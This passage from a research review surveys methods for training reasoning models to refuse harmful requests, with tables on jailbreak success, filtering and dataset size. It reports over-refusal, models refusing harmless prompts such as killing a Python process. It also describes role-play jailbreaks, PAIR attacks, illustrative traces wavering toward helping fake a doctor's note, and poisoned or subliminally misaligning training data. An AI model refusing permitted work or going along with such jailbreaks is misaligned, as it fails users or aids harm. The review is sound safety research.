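Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, use a policy more directly. A strong outside model reads the policy C and writes harmful prompts that would violate it. The student answers each prompt x without seeing the policy, while a reference copy of the same model, which does see it, gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training reduces the difference between the two, summed over the student's response ŷ:

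Σₜ KL( p_student(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ p_reference(· | C, x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As in deliberative alignment, the student learns to behave as if the policy were in its prompt, but here it gets feedback on text it wrote itself.

PolicyAlign reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 12.4%. SFT on safe answers from the outside model reduced it to 13.7%, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 53.4% to 40.4%. With PolicyAlign, that score was 54.2%. This is only indirect evidence about self-written traces, because the two methods differ in their training objective as well as in who wrote the text, and the models were chat models without reasoning traces.

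### STAR-S: recovering from a bad start

In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had a reasoning model generate safety traces and then trained it on them. They gave the model five safety rules based on OpenAI's specifications and five general rules about being informative and helpful. They used 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,000 general prompts.

The model first responds to a WildJailbreak prompt without any rules, which often leads to a harmful answer. The researchers take a stretch of random length from its reasoning trace and start a new trace with it. The model then continues with the rules in its prompt, so it has to correct reasoning that began badly. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and that the reasoning so far may contain errors. The researchers then use the guard model WildGuard to keep only refusals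 of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

Fine-tuning minimises

L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(z, y | x, ẑ) ],

where x is the request, ẑ the flawed opening, z the rest of the trace and y the answer. The model reads ẑ as context, but the loss covers only z and y, so training never rewards it for writing the flawed part. The rules don't appear in the formula because the researchers remove them from the prompt, as OpenAI does.

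The model trained in each round writes the data for the next, but every round of training starts from the original base model. Safety under jailbreaks rose steadily over three rounds, and the main results come from the second. Removing the hints lowered scores in every round, and also removing the flawed openings made the model even less safe. Training a model too much on its own output can make it deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse, so the researchers limited the number of rounds and reused the general examples from the first.

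The table shows the average share of safe responses across six jailbreak benchmarks, and the share of harmless prompts refused across two other benchmarks. "One round, rules only" means the model trained once on its own rule-guided traces, with no flawed openings or hints.

| | R1-distilled 14B: safe | Harmless refused | Qwen3-14B: safe | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
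| Rules in the prompt, no training | 84.4% | 12.9% | 83.8% | 14.8% |
| One round, rules only | 81.1% | 11.6% | 87.4% | 14.0% |
| STAR-1 | 56.6% | 15.0% | 62.5% | 15.9% |
| RealSafe-R1's instruction | 84.2% | 21.7% | 86.2% | 23.3% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 11.6% | 95.8% | 14.1% |

Putting the rules in the prompt produces most of the improvement. STAR-S adds another 9 to 12 points and works without the rules in the prompt. Qwen3-14B refuses more than twice as many harmless prompts as before, though the rules alone have the same effect. Without the five general rules, its refusal rate would have been even higher, at 18.7%. Average scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by half a point or less for both models.

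### SGASA: a model that writes its own guideline

STAR-S still needs people to write the rules. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes SGASA, a method in which the model writes the rules too. It is meant for new kinds of jailbreak that existing policies don't cover well.

The method starts with a small set of harmful and harmless prompts, labelled as such, that look alike on the surface. The model writes more prompts like them, then drafts a guideline for telling the two kinds apart. It tests the draft on 100 prompts of each kind and revises it after seeing up to eight harmful prompts it answered and up to eight harmless ones it refused. After four revisions, it keeps the version that scored best by its own count. To produce training data, the model responds to prompts with the guideline in view, and a rule-based check discards responses that wrongly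 refuse or comply. The student is trained on the rest without seeing the guideline.

Wang and colleagues averaged the rate of safe responses to harmful prompts and the rate of answers to harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.726 to 0.960 with its own guideline in the prompt, and to 0.896 with OpenAI's usage policies instead. After fine-tuning on 200 examples of each kind of prompt, the model scored 0.867 without a guideline in the prompt. It responded safely to 90.0% of harmful prompts, up from 48.6%, but answered only 83.3% of the harmless look-alikes, down from 96.7%.

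In one case, the fine-tuned model refused a harmless story request after reasoning in its trace that the request was fine. The fine-tuned models also remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted their prompts to the model. Two such attacks succeeded 28% to 58% of the time against the fine-tuned 8B and 14B models, compared with 54% to 84% before fine-tuning.

### Does a model repeat its own blind spots?

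SGASA's smallest model, at 4B, wrote a guideline for WildJailbreak that told it to respond as usual to clearly fictional prompts, although fiction is a common disguise for harmful requests. The 8B model's guideline said to refuse certain requests even in a fictional context. When Wang and colleagues gave the 4B model the 8B model's guideline, its score rose from 0.776 to 0.928. The 4B model could therefore follow a good rule that it had failed to write, even after revising its guideline in response to its own errors. This was also the only one of six settings in which a model's own scoring failed to pick the best version. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 14B model's guidelines worked less well than the 8B model's.

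In the STAR-S experiments, Wu and colleagues had three stronger models write traces for the same prompts under the same rules. Students trained on these traces gave safe responses to jailbreaks 87% to 93% of the time, slightly less often than STAR-S models. But the stronger models worked without flawed openings, hints or a second round, so the fairer comparison is with one round of plain self-training. Students of the stronger models then score 6 to 12 points higher for the R1-distilled model and 0 to 4 points higher for Qwen3-14B. Plain self-training seems to work less well than learning from a stronger model, especially for a model with weak safety training, but the extra steps in STAR-S make up for this.

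Those steps bring in outside information, since the hint tells the model that a request is harmful and WildGuard checks its output. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses similar help in a simpler method. It tells the student that a prompt is harmful and to refuse it, then filters the responses with Llama Guard. With SafeChain's prompts, this reduced Qwen3-1.7B's unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 51.1% to 29.2%, compared with 46.6% for STAR-1 and 43.9% for SafeChain.

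Lee and colleagues argue that training a student on its own text also changes its other behaviour less, which is why some projects rewrite outside traces in the student's words. The results partly support this argument. The 0.6B model's average reasoning score fell by 1.0 point with ThinkSafe, 3.3 with STAR-1 and 5.1 with SafeChain, but at 1.7B STAR-1 did not lower the score. In both STAR-S and ThinkSafe, the student learns to act on harm that is labelled, so the training data would leave out any kind of harm that the labels don't cover and the guard doesn't detect.

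Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, tested for blind spots directly by asking models whether answers to jailbreak prompts were safe. They used F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. The 7B R1-distilled model scored 48.4, worse than the 62.4 expected from guessing, and only 32.2 after training on STAR-1. The same training lowered the 14B model's score from 71.1, which is above chance, to 53.9, which is below it. Yong and Bach had found that reasoning models recognise harmful requests well, so judging an answer may be a separate and harder skill, which models evidently don't learn by learning to refuse.

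Their method, SInternal, trains that skill. The student answers each prompt eight times, and for harmful prompts the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then reviews the answers against a list of harms, explaining its reasoning and ending with a verdict. The student learns to reproduce about 6,000 of these reviews but is never directly trained to give safe responses.

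It nevertheless becomes safer when it answers requests itself. The 14B model's rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 44.4% to 6.8%, compared with 18.4% after training on STAR-1, and it still answered 98.0% of harmless XSTest prompts. The unsafe rate was 22.4% after training on the verdicts without explanations. F1 scores rose to between 85.9 and 89.3, but Claude also supplied the correct labels for that test, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with Claude. Llama Guard scored the WildJailbreak responses, so that result doesn't have this problem.

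SInternal works best when the student learns from reviews of its own answers. When the 7B model learned from reviews of the 8B model's answers instead, its unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was 27.6% rather than 21.6%. Together with the 4B model's faulty guideline, this suggests that a student's own output is good training material but something else should judge it. However, one jailbreak designed to hijack a model's safety reasoning succeeded at least 90% of the time against all three SInternal models.

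## Filtering traces and judging their quality

Every source produces some bad traces, and most of these projects discard much of what they generate. SafeChain's teacher model wrote 250,000 responses for a dataset of 40,000. Researchers choose which traces to keep based on their idea of a good one. At a minimum, a good safety reasoning trace contains nothing that would help someone do harm, and it leads to the right answer. But the student model learns to reproduce the whole trace, including any hesitation, so even a harmless trace can be bad training data.

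### Five safe responses out of five

SafeChain's filter keeps a prompt only if Llama Guard labels all five of the teacher's responses safe. Jiang and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it agreed with human labels more often than three alternatives did. If the teacher responds safely to a prompt with probability p, and the five attempts are independent, the filter keeps the prompt with probability p⁵, which is 59% for p = 0.9 and 3% for p = 0.5.

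On 60 StrongREJECT prompts with five attempts each, the 70B teacher responded safely 60.0% of the time, and 33.3% of the prompts got five safe responses. If all the prompts had been equally hard, only about 8% would have got five. So the teacher responds safely to some prompts nearly every time and to others rarely, and the filter strongly favours the easy ones.

About 26% of the disguised harmful prompts are missing from the final dataset, compared with 31% of the plain ones. The counts don't show whether the teacher handled the disguised prompts better or the guard missed more of the teacher's failures on them. They are also approximate, because a total of exactly 40,000 suggests that the researchers trimmed the set after filtering.

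A filter has to check both the trace and the answer, since the two sometimes disagree. When Jiang and colleagues scored them separately on WildJailbreak, 8.1% of the DeepSeek models' responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, and 6.5% had a safe trace and an unsafe answer. But a guard model that reads both still gives only a label, so a trace that identifies the harm and decides firmly gets the same "safe" as one that reaches a refusal haphazardly. SafeChain picks at random among the five responses labeled safe for each prompt.

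### Full marks on three scales

STAR-1's filter also grades the reasoning, but it starts with the prompts. GPT-4o sorted them into the eight categories of harm or "Other", which included harmless requests and requests on which people disagree, such as political topics that countries treat differently. Wang, Tu and colleagues dropped every prompt in "Other".

For each remaining prompt, GPT-4o received the trace, the answer and the relevant policies, and gave a score from 0 to 10 on three scales:

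- **Safety compliance.** The trace and the answer must both be helpful, honest and harmless. Slightly risky wording lowers the score to 8 or 9, and moderately harmful content lowers it to 4 or 5.
- **Policy relevance.** The trace should apply only the rules that fit the request, and it should use what they say. One or two unnecessary rules bring the score down to 8. A trace that names policies without explaining them gets 5 at most.
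- **Reasoning accuracy.** The trace should be logical, complete and consistent with the answer. A trace that contradicts itself gets 2 or 3.

The student never sees the policy itself, so a trace that merely mentions "the privacy policy" can't teach it what that policy requires.

The filter kept only examples that scored 10 on all three scales, which left 2,368, or about 6% of the original 40,961. It rejected traces that refused correctly but cited one irrelevant rule. Wang and colleagues later built a similar filter for harmless prompts that resembled these, replacing the policy scale with one that penalised refusals, and 915 of 1,000 examples got full marks. The harmless set had no policies to cite, which probably explains some of the difference in pass rates.

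This scoring can miss cases where the wrong policy was used, because GPT-4o was given the same policies as the teacher, R1. If GPT-4o had put a request in the wrong category, R1 would have reasoned from the wrong policy, and GPT-4o would have checked the trace against that same policy. The earlier example about finding witnesses may be such a case, since its trace got full marks without mentioning the privacy policy.

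### Trimming the set to 1,000

The 2,368 examples came disproportionately from a few large sources and common categories, so the researchers removed the most over-represented ones. Let N be the number of examples still in the set, N_s the number from the same source as example x, and N_c the number in the same category. The shares are p_s = N_s / N and p_c = N_c / N, and the score for removal is

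P_discard(x) = p_s × p_c, if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers removed the example with the highest score, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were left. They call the score a probability, but the removal is not random.

Suppose ten examples remain and the target is eight. Seven come from source A and three from source B, while six concern crime and four concern privacy. With two sources and two categories, the average share is 0.5 for each. Only source A and crime exceed that average, so only crime examples from source A can be removed. Each scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Removing one leaves nine examples, of which six come from A and five concern crime, so the score falls to 0.67 × 0.56 = 0.37. Removing another of the same kind leaves eight, with five from A and an even split between crime and privacy.

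The rule protects examples from rare sources or categories because they always score 0. The final set is more balanced than the original but still uneven, because some categories started with few examples that had full marks.

To test whether the scoring was worthwhile, Wang and colleagues built a second set of 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7 and trained two student models on each set. The safety results are averages over four benchmarks and the reasoning results are averages over five, all in percentages.

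| Student and training set | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Average safety | Average reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, medium scores | 72.8 | 70.4 | 76.0 | 41.6 |
| 1.5B, full marks | 93.3 | 84.8 | 90.3 | 43.0 |
| 7B, medium scores | 93.3 | 74.0 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| 7B, full marks | 99.0 | 87.6 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

The high-scoring examples made the students 11.9 points safer on average, with almost no difference in reasoning. That is a little under half of the 25-point gap between STAR-1 and a SafeChain sample of the same size. The test doesn't show which of the three scales accounts for the safety gain. A medium-scoring example might contain something harmful or just cite too many rules, and those faults could have very different effects on a student.

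### Safe responses that teach unsafe habits

Zhang, Loye and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, looked more closely at how a bad trace affects the student. Their study also includes the comparison of teacher instructions described earlier. They began by giving the teacher no instructions, to see what a guard filter could achieve alone.

The harmful questions came from HarmBench, a public test set, and the jailbreak templates turned them into 4,000 prompts. After training, the student models were tested on 50 AdvBench questions in three forms: unchanged, rewritten as persuasive appeals, and modified by the PAIR attack.

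For the 7B student, attack success on the unchanged questions fell from 60% to 20%. Under PAIR, it fell only from 66% to 54% (from 33 questions to 27), and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 92% to 90%. Every harmful prompt in the training data was a jailbreak and every response had passed the guard, yet the students mostly learned to refuse undisguised questions.

The researchers found five risky patterns when they read the traces. The table illustrates them with invented examples based on a mild request, in which a user asks the model to play Lucky, a con man who never says no, and to explain in that role how to fake a doctor's note for a week off work.

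| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The trace never recognises that the request is harmful | "Lucky should be sly but charming. I'll have him go through it step by step, with a joke at each stage." |
| Strong vacillation | The trace recognises the harm but considers helping anyway | "Faking a note is fraud. But maybe they really are ill and can't get an appointment, so I could give a rough outline." |
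| Weak vacillation | The trace rejects the harmful request but tries to keep the framing around it | "I won't explain how to fake a note. The user wants Lucky, though, so he can turn them down in character." |
| Harmful additions | The trace gives away useful details, often as a warning | "I shouldn't help. Employers usually spot a fake because the clinic's phone number is wrong." |
| Reasoning–answer inconsistency | The answer contradicts the conclusion of the trace | The trace ends "This is fraud, so I have to refuse", and the answer begins with Lucky's first tip. |

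Weak vacillation looks the least serious, but the study's published examples suggest it can lead to dangerous answers. A refusal given in character hurts nobody, and some users would prefer it to a stock apology. In the example of weak vacillation, a jailbreak prompt calls for two replies, one from an ordinary assistant and one from a character called Hackerman who ignores the rules. In its trace, the model decides to give no real instructions, then starts planning how Hackerman can stay in character without them. In the example of inconsistency, the model also decides to refuse, but Hackerman answers anyway, with dangerous instructions. Once the model has agreed to play a character meant to break the rules, it has to keep that character from giving dangerous instructions for the rest of the response.

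The researchers had OpenAI's o3 label the patterns across the dataset, using detailed definitions. Under these definitions, weak vacillation also includes following the user's demands about format or wording while refusing, and writing the requested story without the harmful details. Most patterns became much rarer after the guard filtered the traces, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 0.33 to 0.66, so a trace with weak vacillation must have been about four times as likely to pass the guard as one without it.

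The guard was working as designed. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it specifically for reasoning traces because older guards often miss harm in the middle of a long trace that ends safely. It rates each trace as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. "Safe" includes any trace that rejects a harmful request, since nobody could misuse it, so weak vacillation counts as safe. This definition suits a guard that screens text before users see it, but training data also has to contain reasoning worth imitating.

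In the experiment with 250 training examples described earlier, attack success fell only once weak vacillation was removed. This is good evidence that the pattern matters, but it comes from one student model and 50 test questions. Traces that waver over a role also tend to come from prompts that assign one, so removing them probably changed the mix of prompts as well as the reasoning. The other patterns had already been removed by then, so the experiment doesn't show what removing weak vacillation alone would have done.

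Filtering out every flawed trace would be expensive. Only 6.6% of the responses (about 264 of 4,000) had none of the five patterns, which probably explains why the training sets in that experiment were so small. Getting 1,000 clean examples this way would require roughly 15,000 responses, each checked by a strong judge model.

### Preventing the faults instead

Having R1 make fewer of these mistakes took less work. RealSafe-R1's instruction already addresses lack of safety awareness. In the improved version, the ban on harmful details targets harmful additions, and the order to refuse at once targets both kinds of vacillation. The improved version also requires the answer to begin with "Sorry" whenever the trace concludes that R1 should refuse, so that the answer matches the trace.

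The table shows how often PAIR succeeded against students trained on each kind of trace, all of which had passed the same guard.

| Instruction to the teacher | R1-distilled 7B | R1-distilled 8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-distilled 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 66% | 82% | 92% | 64% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 58% | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| RealSafe-R1's | 32% | 26% | 32% | 14% | 26% |
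| Improved | 12% | 14% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

The main result is the drop from 63% with plain distillation to 13% with the improved instruction. Most of the drop comes from telling the teacher to look for risks at all, and the extra rules then halve the remaining rate. Short traces written by GPT-4o, which leave less room for hesitation, did about as well overall.

Trace lengths also suggest that the guard had fewer responses to remove when the improved instruction was used. Without an instruction, responses averaged 774 tokens before filtering and 566 afterwards, so the guard removed mainly long ones. With the improved instruction, the averages were 382 and 397.

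Some of the faults remain even in the study's own examples. In one trace generated with the improved instruction, a user asks for instructions for making a poison and demands that the reply begin with a villain's laugh. R1 decides to refuse but plans to open with the laugh, which is weak vacillation by the definitions given to o3. In another example, a student model trained on the improved traces faces a PAIR attack and concludes in its reasoning that it should refuse. Its answer opens with an apology, as the "Sorry" rule had taught it, but then gives the user a step-by-step guide.

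The improved traces also made students refuse more harmless requests. The 7B student refused 6.7% of the borderline XSTest prompts, compared with 2.7% after plain distillation, and Qwen3-14B refused 10.7%, compared with 2.7%. This is a predictable result of telling the teacher to reject any request it judges harmful without looking for another interpretation.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tested the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models. PAIR succeeded against the 7B STAR-1 model 42% of the time, against RealSafe-R1 8% of the time, and against their own student 12% of the time. STAR-1's strict scoring may be part of the reason, because none of its three scales penalises weak vacillation. A trace that refuses to help while staying in character can get full marks if the answer does the same, because it is safe and consistent. But all the harmful training prompts in the Tsinghua study were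 jailbreaks, while STAR-1 mixes many kinds of request, so the difference in prompts could also explain the gap.

### What judges miss

A judge model mostly finds the faults that its instructions describe. o3 could label weak vacillation because people had first read the traces, noticed the pattern and defined it. Newer projects still rely on one general judge. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, a model writes its own traces, and an open model, Qwen3-32B, judges both the traces and the answers and decides which traces to keep.

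Long traces are also harder to judge than short answers. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, traces and answers, and 14 did best on prompts and worst on traces. The guards were far worse at identifying the passage that justified a label, and the best scored below 15 out of 100 for overlap with the passages annotators had marked. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes how a single safety score for a whole stretch of reasoning can hide one unsafe idea inside it. A filter could in principle remove only the unsafe sentence and keep the rest of the trace, but with guards like these it would often remove the wrong sentence.

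Better reading may not be enough, because some of the harm in a dataset isn't in any particular passage. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports an experiment with synthetic records of AI agents using software tools. The prompt used to generate the data called for harmful actions, and removing those actions from the records did not remove the misalignment (harmful behaviour that the developers didn't intend) in models trained on them. The researchers suspect that the prompt affected the whole dataset, perhaps through the choice and order of the tools. This bad instruction seems to have had the opposite effect to the good one in the Tsinghua study, which improved the teacher's traces in ways that a guard couldn't detect. The parallel is only suggestive, because the data are very different from safety reasoning traces.

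Research at Anthropic in 2025 found a stranger version of this effect. A student model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and misalignment could spread in the same way through data that looked harmless. This happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model. The effect should therefore not occur with most of the datasets discussed so far, since DeepSeek-R1 and its Qwen and Llama students have different base models. Self-training meets the condition, but the model already has any trait it might pass on.

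Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found with small models that an example's effect can also depend on the rest of the training set. A judge that reads one example at a time may therefore lack the information it needs. Researchers built the data in both studies to expose such weaknesses, so the results show what a filter can miss but give little evidence of how often ordinary safety traces cause the same problem.

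One alternative is to select examples by what they do to the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) starts from the observation that data which weakens a model's safety often looks benign. During training, each example produces a gradient, which determines how the model's weights would change if it learned from that example. In the simplest form of the method, researchers calculate the gradient g_i for training example i and the gradient g_u for a sample of unsafe behaviour, and then take the inner product

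score(i) = g_i · g_u.

A high score means learning from the example would push the model in roughly the same direction as learning the unsafe behaviour. The researchers can remove the highest-scoring examples, such as the top 10%, without identifying what is wrong with them. Examples with very different content can have similar gradients, so the method could group faults that a reader would not connect.

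For safety reasoning traces, this might catch a pattern like weak vacillation before anyone has named it. It still needs a sample of the unsafe behaviour to compare against, and computing a gradient for each example requires access to the student's weights and more computing power than running a small guard model. The scores are also specific to one model, so a dataset cleaned for one student might need cleaning again for another.

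## How many examples are needed

Strict filtering discards most of what a teacher model writes, so it is practical only if the student needs few examples. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, but STAR-1, R1-ACT and the Tsinghua study each used about 1,000, and a later experiment produced most of the effect with ten. The evidence that so few examples are enough is good for refusing plainly worded harmful requests, but much weaker for refusing disguised ones.

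### SafeChain and STAR-1 at different sizes

Wang, Tu and colleagues trained two R1-distilled models on a random 1,000 SafeChain examples, on all 40,000, and on STAR-1. The table gives average scores, in percent, across four safety benchmarks and across five reasoning benchmarks.

| Training set | 1.5B safety | 1.5B reasoning | 7B safety | 7B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
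| SafeChain, 1,000 | 66.1 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 | 71.3 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 90.3 | 43.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

At 7B, training on forty times as much SafeChain data adds 3.5 points, while switching from the SafeChain sample to STAR-1 adds 26.2. At 1.5B, the extra data adds 5.2 points, but nearly all of that gain comes from JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark with only 100 requests. On StrongREJECT, both models did slightly worse with the full SafeChain dataset than with the sample.

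In and colleagues found even less difference when they repeated the comparison at four model sizes, from 1.5B to 14B, with a judge that checks whether the model complied. Students trained on 1,000 SafeChain examples complied with 70.6% to 74.3% of harmful requests, and those trained on all 40,000 complied with 70.0% to 72.9%. Students trained on STAR-1 complied with 17.5% to 22.7%.

More SafeChain data barely helps, but this may be specific to SafeChain. The models trained on it were already about as safe as their teacher, so more of that teacher's reasoning was unlikely to make them much safer.

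The comparison also can't show that quality matters more than quantity, because the two datasets differ in policy text, teacher, prompts and filter. STAR-1's advantage doesn't come from having more harmful requests, since SafeChain has 17,888, about 18 times as many. The most useful missing test would be to train a student on all 40,961 of STAR-1's unfiltered traces.

### Changing the size alone

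Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested size more directly by training the 7B R1-distilled model on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Attacks succeeded much less often with 1,000 examples than with 100 for every kind of trace they tried, while over-refusal rose slightly. Reasoning scores were stable across all four sizes. They concluded that about 1,000 examples is enough, though they ran this test on only one model.

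*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports results at more closely spaced dataset sizes for a Llama 3.1 model. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,800. Improvement slowed after about 1,000 examples, but the rate was already low at 600, which left little room for improvement.

A rougher comparison extends to 15,000 examples. The Tsinghua researchers trained student models on 1,000 traces written with RealSafe-R1's instruction. They also tested the released RealSafe-R1 models, which were trained on 15,000 traces from the same teacher and instruction. Averaged over plain requests and two attacks, the 7B model trained on 1,000 traces gave unsafe responses 14.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the 7B model trained on 15,000. At 32B, the rates were 7.3% and 5.3%.

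That looks like a benefit from a larger dataset, at least for the smaller student. But the 7B model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 5.3% to 36.0%. RealSafe-R1 has no harmless examples, while the small set came with 100. Leaving the harmless examples out of a 1,000-example set produces much the same benefit and rise in refusals, so the other 14,000 examples may have contributed little.

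Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, cut a set of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples to 700 by looking inside the student. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activations, how likely it was to refuse at each point in its reasoning trace. In poorly aligned models this refusal score rises to a plateau, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. If I is the plateau and I′ is the final score, the misalignment score is

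MS = I − I′,

and the researchers kept the examples with the largest drop.

Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against the 7B R1-distilled model 38.0% of the time before training, 1.0% after training on the full set and 6.0% after training on the 700 selected examples. Across two models and two benchmarks, the versions trained on the 700 failed two to six times as often as those trained on the full set, though both rates were low. The baselines did not include a random sample of 700. Since training on a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain worked nearly as well as training on all of it, it's hard to say how much the careful selection helped.

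### Ten examples

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used far fewer examples in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three datasets. One of these, DirectRefusal, pairs a short, fixed reasoning trace with a refusal. The table gives the average rate of safe responses on three benchmarks of harmful requests, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse.

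| Training set | Examples | Safe responses | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |

Training on ten STAR-1 examples matches training on the full dataset on safety. But a model that refused every request would score 100% on safety, and the model trained on ten examples refused about 70% of harmless prompts. The extra examples in larger datasets seem to help mostly with distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. R1-ACT provides the clearest evidence of this, although its ten examples were all harmful and its full dataset includes harmless ones, so the mix changed along with the size.

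The choice of student probably helped too. s1.1-7B comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that scored 82.8% on the same safety tests. The chat model had already been trained to refuse harmful requests, and most of that behavior was lost during reasoning training, so ten examples may have been enough to restore it. Most of the R1-distilled models started from base models, which had much less refusal behavior to restore.

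### Counting updates instead of examples

Size tests often change the amount of training as well as the amount of data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes this about its own tests, in which larger sets generally meant more optimization steps. A model's weights change once per batch, so N examples in batches of B, repeated for E passes, give

updates = E × ⌈N / B⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For STAR-1 this is 5 × ⌈1,000 / 128⌉ = 5 × 8 = 40.

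| | Examples | Passes | Batch size | Updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 5 | 128 | 40 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | 1 | 128 | about 117 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| R1-ACT | 1,000 | 15 | 16 | about 945 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Multiplying it by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far training can move them in total. This measure is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for STAR-1 and 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ for RealSafe-R1, a difference of a factor of about 1.5, while their numbers of examples differ by a factor of 15. R1-ACT isn't comparable, because In and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

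If Wang, Tu and colleagues used STAR-1's settings for all 40,000 SafeChain examples, the student model trained on them received about 1,565 updates. In that case, neither more data nor more training made SafeChain work well. The Tsinghua student models trained in batches of 48, so a set of 100 examples gave only two or three updates per pass. The weaker results from the smallest sets could therefore reflect too little training as much as too little data.

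The Tsinghua learning-rate test supports this reading. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the 7B model on the same examples at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and got the best balance of safety and reasoning at 5 × 10⁻⁶. At the lowest rate, reasoning scores were slightly better but attacks succeeded much more often. Rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ made the model less safe and clearly worse at reasoning.

A high learning rate may also explain why studies disagree about whether extra examples harm reasoning. Reasoning scores held steady in the Tsinghua size test, but Xie and colleagues saw average accuracy fall from 56.6% to 16.4% as they went from 100 DirectRefusal examples to 600. They trained at 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that worked best at Tsinghua. With STAR-1, their student lost 17 points of reasoning accuracy. The original STAR-1 tests used a fifth of their learning rate and found an average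 loss of 1.1 points. The students and benchmarks also differ, so the learning rate is only a likely cause.

### Why so few might be enough

One explanation is that the model already has the latent safety awareness described earlier, and training may only need to activate it. R1-ACT's dataset is good evidence for this. Each harmful example consists of one sentence restating the request, one sentence in which GPT-4o judges whether it is harmful and explains why, and a fixed closing sentence. Training on 900 of these and 100 harmless examples reduced the 7B student's average compliance from 79.1% to 17.1%. Such brief examples can't teach a model much about crime or poisons, so it must have had most of that knowledge already.

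Yin and colleagues offer evidence that doesn't involve training the model. They found that a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace. Switching some of them off brought the success rate of attacks below 10%. The refusal score alone is less convincing because the researchers trained the classifier behind it on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary chat, so it may partly detect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

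Earlier results with small datasets inspired STAR-1. As Wang, Tu and colleagues recount, LIMA (2023) fine-tuned a 65B model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got results comparable to those of models trained on far more. In 2025, LIMO did something similar for mathematics with 817 examples, and s1 cut a reasoning dataset from 59,000 examples to 1,000. The analogy with safety training is imperfect, because a model can do well on a benchmark of harmful requests by giving the same answer to all of them, which wouldn't work on a mathematics test.

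That suggests a less favourable explanation, that refusing is simply an easy habit to learn. The ten-example results fit this explanation well, and so do some of R1-ACT's failures. The 7B model has learned to check whether a request is harmful, but its judgement is still poor. When a user asks how to kill a Python process, the model labels the request potentially harmful in its trace and refuses. When another asks how to make and store chlorine gas "purely for educational purposes", it labels the request not harmful and helps.

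Both explanations are probably partly right. Existing knowledge would explain why models trained on the better small datasets still answer most harmless prompts, and the ease of refusing would explain why safety scores rise before the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Reasoning traps without refusals

If the knowledge is already there, training that never mentions refusal might also draw it out. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tested this with 72,000 examples, which they call cunning data, based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for trick questions. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, although the short distance makes walking seem sensible.

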